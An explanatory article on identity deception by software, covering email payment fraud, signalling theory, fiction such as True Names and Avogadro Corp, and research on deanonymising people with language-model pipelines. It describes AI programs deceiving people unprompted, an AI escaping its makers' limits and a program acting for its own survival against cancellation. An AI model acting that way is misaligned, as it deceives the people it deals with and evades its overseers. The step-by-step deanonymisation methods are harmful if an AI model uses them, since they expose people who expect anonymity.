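# Identity Deception and Social Engineering by Hostile Software

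## How identity works on a network and how it is faked

Identity deception on a computer network means misleading people about whom or what they are dealing with. Much of it serves social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, information, money or approval. People did this by letter and telephone long before they did it by computer, but software now does part of the work and sometimes most of it. Software is hostile if it acts against the interests of the people it deals with, either because its operator wants it to or because it pursues a task that way.

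One well-documented version is business email compromise, in which a thief takes over or imitates a business email account and persuades someone to send money. The FBI's internet crime complaint centre, IC3, counted $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, more than from any other category except investment fraud. It is harder to say how much of this involves AI. The FBI's annual report gave AI its own section for the first time that year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the total at 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. Those figures depend on victims noticing or suspecting AI, so they could be too high or too low.

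### The parts of an identity

In person, a body ties an identity to one person. In *Identity and deception in the virtual community*, a study of Usenet discussion groups in the mid-1990s, Donath (1998) described this norm as "one body, one identity" and observed that the online world has no body to tie an identity to one person. On a network, several separate things serve this purpose, and people call all of them "identity" in everyday speech.

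An identifier is a label, such as a name, address or account, that points to someone. A credential supports a claim to an identifier, such as a password, key or certificate. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, is stricter, calling the password or key an "authenticator" and keeping "credential" for the record that ties an authenticator to an identifier. Authentication checks that whoever uses an identifier holds the right credential. Authorization determines whether a party, whoever it is, may do or approve a particular thing.

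There is usually a person behind a digital identity, but the system may know nothing about that person. NIST accepts this as normal. A digital identity is unique within a service, but the real-life identity behind it may remain unknown, and a service that doesn't need to know it can use pseudonymous accounts. Problems arise when someone treats a successful login as proof of who is typing.

### A payment request from a real account

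Suppose Maria runs purchasing at a company and Ben pays its invoices. Ben gets a message from Maria's address, in the same thread where they have been discussing a supplier's bill. According to the message, the supplier has changed banks. It includes the new account details and a request to pay today because deliveries stop tomorrow.

Maria did not write the message. Two weeks earlier she had followed a link to a fake login page that relayed traffic between her and the real one. She got into her mail as usual, but the attacker kept a copy of her session token, which a site uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in. After that he mostly read her mail. ITWeb's *When digital trust and human behaviour collide* (2026) describes this waiting period in ordinary cases of invoice fraud. The intruder learns who pays whom, what the invoices look like and when they fall due, then sends a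 real invoice with a new account number in an existing email thread.

Ben checks the sender's address, and it is exactly Maria's. The mail system accepts the message because the login check covers only whether the session belongs to Maria's account, and it does. A session carries forward the result of an earlier authentication, and in NIST's definition a session hijacker gets in after that authentication has succeeded. The spam filter doesn't stop the message either, since it comes from a legitimate account. The identifier is genuine and the authentication is valid, so the only error is Ben's inference that Maria sent the message because it came from her account.

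Someone who doubts an email can reply to ask whether the sender is genuine, but an attacker who controls the sender's account can answer. In a campaign against energy companies that Microsoft described in January 2026, attackers used hijacked accounts to deceive colleagues and outside contacts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Energy Firms Targeted in SharePoint AiTM Session Hijacking*, they sent more than 600 emails to people they picked from recent threads. When suspicious recipients asked whether the emails were genuine, the attackers replied from the hijacked account that they were, then deleted the exchange.

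An out-of-band check would help Ben. This means confirming the request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply, such as ringing Maria on the number in the company directory. FBI IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends using a second channel to confirm any change in account details. ITWeb adds that the number must already be on file, which matters because fraudsters often supply a second channel of their own. Computer Weekly's *‘Dual-channel’ attacks are the new face of BEC in 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm LevelBlue counted over 5,000 attacks in 2025 that tried to move the victim to another medium, two-thirds of them to text messages. A vendor's customers are not a random sample, but the reason for the tactic is clear, since the employer's security staff cannot see a conversation on a private phone.

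Authorization rules can also stop a fraudulent payment when everyone involved is mistaken about who requested it. The Straits Times' *‘Do it now’* (2026) describes a healthcare firm in Singapore whose finance chief took orders over Microsoft Teams from two impostors posing as the chairman and the managing director. The report mentions no hijacked account. She nearly sent 120,000 Singapore dollars, but company rules required a physical signature on the payment slip, and the deception came out when she spoke to the real managing director. If the rules had accepted approval by chat message, the impostors could have supplied it.

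Singapore's police counted 262 such cases in the first half of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier. Losses rose from 19.5 million to 57.3 million Singapore dollars, so the average loss per case grew from about 125,000 to almost 219,000.

### Costly signals and cheap ones

Ben cannot see who is typing, so he relies on signals such as the sender's address, tone and knowledge of the invoice. Donath took a framework for this from biologists' work on why animals do not cheat more than they do. The biologist Amotz Zahavi had proposed that a signal is reliable when producing it takes resources that only an honest sender has. A stag with huge antlers must be strong, because a weak one could not carry them. Donath calls these assessment signals. A conventional signal is linked to a trait only by custom. Anyone can wear a T-shirt with the word "Powerlifter" on it, and if enough weak people do, the shirt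 no longer indicates strength.

People keep using conventional signals because they take little effort to send or read. An employer can read a CV in a minute, but an interview long enough to expose a liar takes hours, which many jobs don't justify. Punishing liars can keep such signals reliable, as it does for medical qualifications, but someone has to catch them first, and checking takes effort and can be risky. Anyone who challenges the man in the T-shirt to a fight may get hurt if he turns out to be strong. Office staff face a similar risk when a request appears to come from the chairman. "How do you reject that request?" asked a director of the Singapore firm. A clerk loses nothing by doubting an impostor but may get into trouble for doubting the real chairman, and the impostor is counting on that.

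A signal's class can change with the technology. For years, the software that posted Usenet messages filled in the sender's account name automatically, and changing it took considerable knowledge. Later programs let users type anything in that field, which turned it from an assessment signal into a conventional one. The header looked the same as before, and few readers would have had reason to examine it closely.

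### Donath's kinds of deception

In category deception, someone falsely claims to be a certain type of person. A male university student posed as an eighth-grade girl on Usenet and advised cat owners to stop their pets chewing wires by spraying hydrogen peroxide, which would have badly hurt the cats. Some readers blamed the bad advice on the writer's supposed age. Donath argues that people settle on a category early and then interpret later evidence to fit it. The most common form she saw was status inflation, such as people falsely claiming to be hackers or bodybuilders.

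Impersonation is posing as a particular real person or organisation. Donath was surprised that even crude attempts could work. Many forgers just signed the victim's name and left the header unchanged. In one of her cases, a forerunner of Maria's, a new user left a terminal without logging off, and somebody posted an anti-Semitic letter from his account. The administrators believed that he hadn't written it, but a later search of the archive for his messages would find the letter and not the corrections other people had written.

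Identity concealment is deception by omission. On Usenet, some people hid their identities to harass others, switching names faster than others could filter them out. Many more had good reasons to hide, such as an illness or a disapproving employer. Donath distinguishes anonymity from pseudonymity. A lasting pseudonym can gain or lose a reputation without anyone knowing the name behind it, whereas an anonymous message has no history by which readers can judge it.

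### When fluent text, voices and faces cost almost nothing

Donath wrote when only a person could play a role convincingly. She thought that writing style might be an assessment signal, since it takes years of living a role to sound right in it, but she left open whether this held in a medium with as few cues as Usenet. She had fewer doubts about photographs. When a member of a weightlifting group posted a picture of himself, she treated it as proof that a boast could not provide.

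Software that produces text, pictures and speech on demand pushes several of these signals the way the Usenet header went.

| Signal | What used to stand behind it | With cheap synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| A stated name, job or skill | Nothing but custom | As weak as before, in greater volume |
| Fluent writing in the right idiom | Years in the role or trade | Close to worthless as evidence about the writer |
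| A photograph | A body in front of a camera | A generated picture will do |
| A familiar voice or face on a call | The person | Weaker; how much weaker is a matter for experiment |
| Good answers in a remote interview | The applicant's own knowledge | Evidence that the knowledge is available, perhaps from a program |
| A long record of useful posts | Effort over years | The effort shrinks, the years do not |
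| Control of a private key | A secret that the holder keeps | Hard to forge as ever, still possible to steal |
| Ink on a payment slip in the office | Someone in the building | Little changed |

An attacker can use signals that are easy to fake to steal the hard-to-fake ones at the bottom of that table. Writing fluent prose won't reveal somebody's private key, but Maria lost her session because a message persuaded her to follow a link, and such messages are now easy to produce.

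The evidence that fraudsters use machines to write their emails is suggestive but not firm. LevelBlue's researchers say that fraud emails, once terse, are growing longer and more polished, and that the long ones often appear to be machine-written, though the researchers can judge this only by how the emails read. The director in Singapore thought the impostors' good English had made them more believable. Readers who still rely on clumsy language as a warning sign will now be wrong more often.

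Identity deception also makes it harder for honest people to be believed. Usenet groups that had suffered many trolls, people who posed as sincere members to start fights, began to turn away real beginners who asked naive questions. If people stop accepting a voice on the telephone as proof of identity, a daughter who really has lost her phone will have a harder time convincing her parents.

### The levers of persuasion

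A false identity gets the attacker a hearing. To get the money he also needs a pretext, the false story that makes a request seem reasonable, and some pressure to act on it. A deceptive message written for one person or a small group is called spear phishing, and its pretext can draw on what the sender knows about the target. The pressure tends to come from a few familiar levers:

- Authority: the "chairman" tells the finance office to send him the company's accounts.
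- Urgency: in the example that opens TechTarget's *CISO's guide*, the boss is at dinner with a client, has forgotten her card and needs an employee's card details now.
- Liking: a friend from months of chat about gardening asks for a small loan.
- Reciprocity: the stranger who fixed your printer over the phone would like your password to finish the job.
- Agreement of others: "The rest of your team has already confirmed their details."

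Authority and urgency dominate reports of payment fraud, which makes sense because both work within a single message and discourage the phone call that would expose the fraud. Liking takes longer to build. It required a human fraudster to spend weeks typing to each victim, so automation could change the economics of fraud most here.

### Software as the deceiver

Hostile software covers three arrangements. The first is a tool run by a criminal, such as a program that drafts the fraudulent email he then sends. The intent is all his, and the software saves him labour. The second is a self-spreading program, which needs no operator once it is released. An email worm, for example, mails itself to everyone in an infected machine's address book, so it reaches each recipient under the name of somebody they know and uses a new identity with each machine it infects. The third is an AI agent, which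 is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language) given tools and a goal. It takes many steps without a person directing each one, and it might tell a stranger that it is human because the task goes more smoothly that way, though nobody asked it to lie.

The difference hardly matters to the person deceived, but it does matter for punishment, which in Donath's account is one of the main things that keep easily faked signals honest. A criminal who uses a tool can go to prison, but whoever wrote a worm may be impossible to find, and an agent's owner may not have wanted any deception.

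A person or program can deceive others by learning, borrowing or inventing an identity. Learning an identity means finding out who someone is, whom they trust and what they are expecting to pay. Linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person is called deanonymisation. Borrowing an identity means posing as a real person, as the intruder in Maria's mailbox did and as a caller with a cloned voice does. Inventing one means fabricating a persona, which leaves no real person to contact for confirmation. A single party can also invent many personas and pose as a crowd, which is called a Sybil attack. The fraud against Ben required learning before borrowing, with two weeks of reading before one short email. Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) centres on the danger of having one's identity learned, in a world where hackers guard their legal names above everything else.

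## How fiction imagined software that deceives people about identity

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, got the idea for his novella *True Names* from an online chat in 1978 or 1979. He was connected to a university computer from home when a stranger messaged him through Talk, an early form of instant messaging. Each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge gave up first, saying he had to stop because he was really a "personality simulator". He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that he realized afterwards he had just lived a science fiction story. *A Scientist's Art* (Hafner, 2001) gives a fuller version of the excuse, in which Vinge said his artificial nature would become obvious if he kept talking. Much of the plot comes from that joke, because the hackers in the novella believe that any program posing as a person will give itself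 away if the conversation goes on long enough.

The internet had a couple of hundred host machines in 1981, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*. In *True Names*, Vinge (1981) imagined a country where nearly everyone works through a network. Skilled users attach electrodes to their scalps and experience the network as a landscape of swamps and castles, which they call the Other Plane. A group of hackers, or "warlocks", called the Coven meets there in a castle under invented names and in invented bodies. Their pranks are expensive. One member, Robin Hood, cut the government's tax revenue by three percent in a year. Each member hides his or her real identity from the others and spends a good deal of time trying to discover theirs.

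### What a legal name gives away

The title of Vinge's *True Names* comes from old stories in which anyone who learned a sorcerer's true name could destroy or enslave him. Even a weak enemy could do it, because the spells were routine and widely known. The same is true on Vinge's network, where the powers someone gains by learning a name are mostly ordinary administrative ones.

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in a bungalow in northern California, and in the Coven he is known as Mr. Slippery. To keep anyone from connecting the two names, he routes his connection through several carriers, pays for computing time on satellites from dummy accounts and avoids the government's standard encryption. To read his messages, he copies an entire public bulletin board and searches it at home, so that no outside record shows which ones interested him. These precautions fail when government agents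 drive up to his house and call him Mr. Slippery.

The agents can follow him without breaking his encryption by monitoring his home computer. This is how Virginia, the agent in charge, finds him on the network when he has taken the shape of a dog. They can jail him, or take away his licence to use a computer in an economy where 98 percent of jobs involve one. They also know where his body is, and later send helicopter gunships to it. A legal name is an identifier that leads to a house and a livelihood, which other people can take away.

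Erythrina, another member of the Coven, has discovered that the warlock Wiley J. Bastard is a life-insurance salesman from Peoria. Wiley knows she has found him out and expects blackmail at worst. He does not realise that his name also lets her read everything he sends and receives.

Vinge carefully works out how a hidden name can be discovered. For three months the government tried and failed to trace the best hackers through the network. Then its investigators guessed that people who were good at inventing worlds would enjoy the Other Plane, so they began watching artists and novelists. They soon reached Pollack, whose interactive novels were the best in the world. He had hidden his connection, but he showed the same talent under both names. Once the investigators suspected him, they needed only time to find the evidence.

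The warlocks hunt one another in much the same way, with programs that search government personnel records for quirks they have noticed in the castle (researchers have since tried this sort of matching on real accounts). These searches often fail. The Slimey Limey's face is so ordinary that Mr. Slippery suspects it is the man's real one, and he spends months devising a way to search photograph files for it. He finds nothing, and the group concludes that the Limey's apparent slips, including a British accent that comes and goes, are probably part of the disguise.

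### A program too slow for conversation

The agents want Pollack's help against the Mailman, a member of the Coven who communicates only through a teleprinter in the corner of the castle's hall. A visitor types a message, and an hour or a week later the machine prints a reply of up to several thousand words. For a long time the others take him for a fool with weak equipment. When he turns out to be powerful, Erythrina theorizes that he is an alien agent in the asteroid belt, at least half an hour away by radio, who adds delay so that nobody can track his changing distance from Earth.

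The Mailman is a program on Earth, not a living mind at the far end of a bad connection, as both theories assume. It needs hours of computing to sustain seconds of self-awareness. Erythrina works out at the end that it had been running for several years but had been conscious in anything like the human sense for only fifteen or twenty hours.

The delay protects the program because the warlocks rely on live conversation to catch simulators. Erythrina doesn't think one has ever fooled her for more than a few minutes, and Mr. Slippery knows to look for repetition and an inability to handle strange replies. But nobody can interrupt a letter or watch its writer hesitate, so a pause that would expose a program in conversation looks like an eccentric's habit on the teleprinter.

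The Mailman has other cover too. It leaves tasks that need a quick response to simpler programs, such as the two simulated removal men who delivered the teleprinter and correctly answered every question at the castle gate. Mr. Slippery notices that the Mailman can act fast when it wants to and wrongly concludes that its slowness must be a pose. Some hackers, the "werebots", like to pose as humans who can turn into machines, so a real machine among them hardly needs a disguise. Vinge had made the reverse joke when he told a stranger on Talk that he was a program.

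### Promises to recruits, and a stand-in for one of them

The Mailman gains followers by offering them power in the physical world. Its first recruit is a werebot called DON.MAC, whom the others believe to be extremely rich. A coup in Venezuela serves as an advertisement for the scheme. Wiley heard about parts of the coup in advance, and DON.MAC is supposedly in Venezuela now, running the country. Wiley expects to get a country too, but hasn't been told which one. The recruits carefully remove every page the teleprinter prints, so the rest of the Coven has nothing to examine.

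Part of the story is true, as the government later confirms that outsiders were behind the coup. But Erythrina searches Venezuela's databases for a long time and finds no sign of DON.MAC giving orders there. She suspects that the Mailman is dealing with the warlocks one at a time, weakest first, drawing each in far enough to learn his name and then destroying him. Vinge never shows a killing, only one man's disappearance and a theory that fits it, but by the end Erythrina speaks of the murder as settled.

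Meanwhile DON.MAC still turns up at the castle, smirking and urging the others to join, but a simulator is playing him. Unlike an ordinary impostor, it helps the Mailman by keeping DON.MAC's friends from noticing that he is missing and looking for him. DON.MAC is also a useful victim because he always claimed to be part machine and often left a simulator to stand in for him, so his friends already had an innocent explanation for a fixed smile and a repetitive sales pitch.

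### How the deceptions come out

For thirty years the government has been handing its decisions to programs that allocate money, suggest laws and plan military strategy. It notices the Mailman because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper, and somebody sees that these don't match the decisions going out in the commission's name. Investigators then find that the intruder has altered the decision programs as well as the data.

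They could directly check only the older departments, where about thirty percent of the decision programs showed tampering. The figure for the rest is unknown. The paper records served as an out-of-band check because the Mailman could not reach them, but the screw commission still had them only because it was behind the times.

Erythrina finds out about DON.MAC by watching him for two thousand hours after the coup, partly in person and partly with automatic monitors. That is twelve weeks of continuous observation, and in all that time there is never a person behind the mask. A single conversation would have told her little, since DON.MAC might have been busy elsewhere and left his simulator running, but such a long absence is suspicious.

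Even then the simulator nearly passes as a person. In the climax, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina seize most of the world's computing power to hunt the Mailman, and find that their opponent is a hugely enlarged DON.MAC. Mr. Slippery concludes that DON.MAC has been the Mailman all along, and DON.MAC doesn't deny it. When Erythrina accuses him of being an empty program, he smirks, which strikes Mr. Slippery as somehow the wrong reaction. Vinge concedes that so short a meeting could not supply hard evidence and that Erythrina is relying partly on intuition. She is right this time, but the Coven had known the Mailman for a couple of years, and its best judge of simulators had believed that the thing on the teleprinter was alive.

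### A conversation the eavesdroppers never heard

After the battle, Pollack works for the government under supervision. Virginia's office visits him in person because it believes he could fake anything said over a telephone. On the network, she has to watch him through a simulated frog on his shoulder, which relays what it sees and hears. When the Slimey Limey warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active and that its style resembles Erythrina's, Pollack alters a few hundred bits of the relay so that the frog reports the name "Robin Hood" instead. He also has to alter the record before and after the name, and hope that the Limey will go along when he starts calling the suspect "he".

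To find out whether Erythrina has become a new Mailman, Pollack flies east, collects a gun he had mailed to a Boston railway station, and takes it to her apartment block in Providence. He has imagined several people who might be behind her red-haired sorceress persona. A small, stooped old woman answers the door and says that her granddaughter Deborah is out shopping. Pollack realizes that the old woman is Erythrina when it strikes him that Deborah is more a grandmother's name and he notices that she is dressed in brilliant red.

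She is Debby Charteris, a retired programmer who has had a stroke and whose attention now drifts. Online, her own software hides this. It detects a lapse, reloads the last thirty seconds of her short-term memory and, when the lapse is serious, fills in for her for several seconds. Mr. Slippery had occasionally seen her freeze and blamed the satellite link. Without knowing it, he had at times briefly been dealing with a program instead of a woman he knew well.

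Pollack assumes that the room has microphones and speaks carefully. Charteris tells him that the Mailman was a National Security Agency experiment in automated system protection. Managers had cancelled it about ten years earlier, but someone had carelessly left it running. She then tells him not to worry about the listeners, who can hear only "tearful chitchat", a forged conversation in which Pollack is overcome at finding her old and she consoles him. They will never learn about the gun, or hear her say that she has rebuilt the Mailman's core to take in her own personality and that it will carry on when her body dies.

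The officials listen to the meeting through a microphone, so the conversation reaches them as data, like everything else on the network, and Charteris forges it. They had thought a face-to-face meeting was safe because the physical world was the one place where they still had the upper hand. Vinge doesn't explain how Charteris does it, but an agent in the room would have been much harder to fool. Pollack is in the room and decides to trust her, though he too has only her word and the fact that he is still alive.

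### What readers made of it

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. He took the story to be about how people use symbols to cope with things they don't understand. If an architect invents a new way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door, a knob and an "EXIT" sign will show every visitor how to use it without explaining what it is. Minsky mostly admired this arrangement and thought that the conscious mind deals with the rest of the brain in the same way. He did not apply the idea to DON.MAC, but it helps explain why DON.MAC's stand-in works, since the steel body and the smile were enough for his friends to know how to treat him.

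Minsky worried about programs that people trust without understanding. He argued that anyone who lets a servant choose how to reach a goal risks finding out too late that the servant misunderstood it. He thought the greatest danger was a goal-seeking program that makes itself more powerful, because even slight carelessness in its design could lead it to put its own aims ahead of its makers'. He cited the Mailman as an example, and the plot supports this, since the program was built to protect the system and came to protect it from everyone, including its owners. He also asked whether Erythrina's copy would be an extension of her or a new being that merely resembled her. He left the question open, though the answer would determine whether Pollack will one day be talking to his friend or to a very good impersonation of her.

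Fourteen years after publication, Vinge told Kelly that he thought the technical side had held up. He cited MUDs, the shared online worlds of the time, where some participants were programs, a few of them very good, and said that "you never quite know who you're dealing with."

Hackers took to the story early. The programmer Richard Stallman used to say that the story best expressed the spirit of hacking, according to the entry on Vinge's collection *True Names ... and Other Dangers* in an online hackers' bibliography. *True Risks?*, by the historian Janet Abbate, gives the fullest account of the novella's influence. It links the novella to Habitat, a multiplayer world that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, whose designers named it as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the currency. Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, described himself as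 one of the people who devoted their careers to building what Vinge had imagined.

The Cypherpunks matter more for the subject of identity. This mailing list, started in 1992, promoted anonymous mail relays, digital money and encryption for the public, and encouraged newcomers to read *True Names*. Tim May, a central member and former Intel physicist, had read it in 1986 and used the phrase "True Name" in his 1988 *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He asked why people accept that governments should issue their names. He also argued that someone who has spent years building up a pseudonym has a good reason not to disgrace it, which is close to what Donath observed on Usenet. Abbate thinks May misread the story's politics. May saw a form of capitalism without government, but Vinge's hackers have little respect for property, and power in the story goes to those with hardware and skill.

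The feared enemy has also changed. Vinge's warlocks hide from the state, whereas Abbate finds the nearest modern equivalent of a true name in an American's Social Security number, which a thief can use to ruin its owner's credit. Her newest sources date from 2009, and she judged then that the story's only technical element still far from reality was self-aware programs that have their own desires and act spontaneously. Programs that act without step-by-step direction are now ordinary products, though self-awareness is still as disputed as it was.

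### Other ways to be someone else

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) made identity a matter of computer records before Vinge did. As Abbate describes it, everyone in the novel has a computer code that fixes their standing in society, and an expert can write himself a new identity or wreck an enemy's credit record. Brunner's computers are tools that people use on one another, but in several other novels the software itself presents a false identity, by methods that *True Names* leaves out or barely touches.

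In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), Mike, the computer that runs most of the systems in a lunar colony, becomes conscious and joins a plot against the colony's rulers. The rebels need a leader, so Mike invents a politician named Adam Selene and plays him, at first as a voice on the telephone and later as a face on video. Only a few conspirators know that Selene has no body. Because Selene is invented, he can't meet somebody who knew the real man well, as DON.MAC's stand-in could in principle have done. Mike also runs the telephones, so a follower who calls Selene to check that he is real reaches Mike.

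In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute impersonates people its target already knows. It wants a hacker named Case to help it escape the limits its makers placed on it. It talks to him in simulated scenes, appearing as an old underworld contact from Japan or as the Finn, a dealer in stolen goods. Wintermute has access to Case's memories and can take its disguises from them. It doesn't try very hard to convince him that he is meeting the real Finn. It uses a familiar manner to get him to listen, which suggests that a known face might influence people even after they realize it is false. Wintermute also controls Case's employer, Armitage, a false personality it has built in the body of a mentally broken soldier.

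Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) follows Robert Gu, a poet recovering from Alzheimer's who returns to a world where people routinely appear to one another as projected images. The review in Strange Horizons describes how Gu becomes the pawn of the Mysterious Stranger, an avatar who offers him a Faustian pact. The Stranger sometimes speaks through the online presence of Zulfikar Sharif, a student who wants to interview Gu. Sharif loses control of this presence, and more than one party takes turns using it, though the real Sharif still appears at times. Gu has only the speaker's manner to judge who is speaking, and catching one impostor doesn't help him know who will use the same presence later. The Stranger is one guise of a manipulator called Rabbit, and The Alexandrian observes that Vinge never settles who or what Rabbit is.

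Email, the medium of so much real fraud, plays little part in the early stories, as Abbate remarks. William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) centers on it. A team at a large internet company writes a program that rewords users' messages so that recipients are more likely to agree. When managers threaten to cancel the project, its designer secretly instructs the program to work for the project's survival, but never tells it to deceive anyone. The program starts altering mail and sending its own, and employees supply it with servers and staff because colleagues appear to have asked for them. It can do this without a voice or an invented person because, like the intruder in Maria's mailbox, it has the use of real accounts.

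### Claims that can be tested

Taken as predictions, the stories make at least five claims about real people and real software:

1. Whoever learns the legal name behind a pseudonym gains practical power over its owner, and traits that show under both names can be enough to find it.
2. People who would catch a program within minutes in live conversation will accept it as a person for months or years if it communicates slowly and in writing.
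3. Software can produce a voice and a face that people trust, whether these belong to an invented leader or to someone the target knows.
4. A program pursuing a goal will deceive people about who is speaking, or about what a colleague wrote, without any instruction to deceive.
5. Records and meetings outside a deceiver's reach expose the deception, while checks that pass through systems it controls come back clean.

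## How software finds out who someone is

In *True Names*, the investigators found Roger Pollack by looking only among people with a gift for inventing worlds. Deanonymisation outside fiction also works by ruling people out, and the information in each clue can be measured in bits. One bit halves the number of people who fit. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and halving that number 33 times leaves about one, so 33 bits will single out almost anyone. A fact that is true of one person in *n* supplies log₂ *n* bits.

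Suppose an anonymous poster mentions that she lives in a certain city of 100,000 people. That reveals about 16.3 bits of identifying information. Her birthday, without the year, adds 8.5 bits and her sex adds one, which leaves about 137 people (100,000 divided by 365 and then by 2). If she also mentions an occupation that one person in 200 holds, that adds another 7.6 bits, and the expected number of matches drops to about 0.7.

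Someone else may fit the description even when the expected number of other matches is below one. If 0.7 other residents fit it on average, the chance that at least one does is roughly even, and picking at random among the matches would give the wrong person more than a quarter of the time. The sum also assumes that the facts are independent. If nine in ten people in her occupation are women, her sex adds only 0.15 bits once the occupation is known, while a man's would add 3.3.

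Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, full date of birth and sex are enough to identify 87 percent of the US population, a figure cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

### Matching one record to another

The standard method for doing this by computer comes from an attack on film ratings. Netflix had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a data-mining contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed an attacker who knows a handful of films that somebody has watched and roughly when, perhaps from public reviews. Picking one record out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits. The method has three steps:

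1. Score every record by how well it agrees with what the attacker knows, allowing for small errors in ratings and dates.
2. Give rare attributes more weight. The weight shrinks with the logarithm of a film's audience, so agreement on a film that 50 people rated counts about three times as much as agreement on one that 100,000 rated.
3. Accept the best match only if its score stands clear of the second best. Otherwise, give no answer.

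The last step is needed because some record always scores highest, even if the target isn't in the dataset. Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target was often missing.

The attack works because such data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated only a tiny fraction of the available films, and for the vast majority of records Narayanan and Shmatikov found no other record that was even similar. The attack can therefore still work when the attacker's dates are two weeks off and some of the ratings are completely wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov used reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users, and could see their apparent political preferences.

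Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a version of this attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix users, after adding noise to the ratings and dates. With eight ratings, the 2008 method found the right record more than 98 percent of the time. With two, it did so 56 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. GPT-5 reached 79 percent with two ratings, while Claude 4.5 averaged 53 percent and varied a lot from sample to sample. A pool of 1,000 is an easy test, since picking out one person takes only about ten bits of information. But the language models were given only general instructions in plain English, without a specially designed scoring rule.

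### Writing style

Most of what people put online is prose, and one way for software to identify who wrote it is to count the writer's habits. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which different people use in different proportions. One such ratio reveals very little, so the software measures many and compares the resulting profile with those of known authors.

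Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tried to identify writers from among as many as 100,000 candidates. According to a plain-English summary quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized* (2012), the program was right 80 percent of the time when it could decline to guess. It correctly identified only about 10 percent of all the authors, though a random guess would have a one-in-100,000 chance of being right.

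Style matching needs samples of the target's writing under a known name, and people write differently in different settings. In experiments, people with no special training also defeated several style-matching methods by disguising their own style or imitating someone else's. More recent systems combine style matching with language models. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that gives a language model measurements of style to consider when it compares authors.

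### From personal details to a name

Language models can also use what a person writes about, not just how often they use words like "since" and "because". *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well these models infer personal attributes, such as location, occupation and income, from ordinary text. The models of the time could already do this on an unprecedented scale, and neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training prevented it. The study also raised the possibility that chatbots could draw out personal information with questions that seem harmless.

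Attributes narrow down who someone is, but identifying the person still requires a search for someone who matches them. A 2025 system called AutoProfiler extracted attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues, but its makers still searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched. Lermen and colleagues automated that search.

Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It named the right person in 226 cases, or 67 percent, and the wrong one in 25. In nearly all the rest it gave no name. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. On two smaller Reddit groups, it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people discussing careers in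 software, whose posts contained fewer distinctive details.

It is hard to tell how much of this success belongs to the model and how much to the search engine. So Lermen and colleagues also ran tests on fixed collections of accounts, dividing the work into four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as places, jobs, hobbies and opinions.
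- **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
- **Compare.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate.
- **Abstain.** The system ranks its matches by confidence, and the attacker throws away those below a chosen threshold.

This is the 2008 method applied to prose instead of columns of data. Judging it requires both precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people he correctly identifies. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

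| Task | Candidates | Recall of the adapted 2008 method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 90% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Match users across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

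The top row is a little unfair to the older method. To use that method on professional profiles, Lermen and colleagues reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, which leaves out most of what people write. The film forum comparison is fairer because both methods used the same extracted titles, ratings and dates. The language models still did better there, but at 99 percent precision they found fewer than three users in a hundred.

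Comparing candidates helped a lot on Hacker News, where search alone reached a recall of only 4.4 percent at 99 percent precision, but it may not help with every kind of text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether a chatbot company could recognise users by their prompts if an intermediary hid their account details. The risk was substantial, but in preliminary experiments, re-ranking the matches with a language model did not improve on the best other method.

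### People who expected to stay anonymous

Everyone in the Hacker News test had publicly linked their account to a real name. Such people may write more freely about their jobs and towns than someone with a secret to keep, and removing their names afterwards doesn't change that. The Reddit tests matched two halves of one account, which resemble each other more than two accounts whose owner is trying to keep them separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and that their recall figures may be too high.

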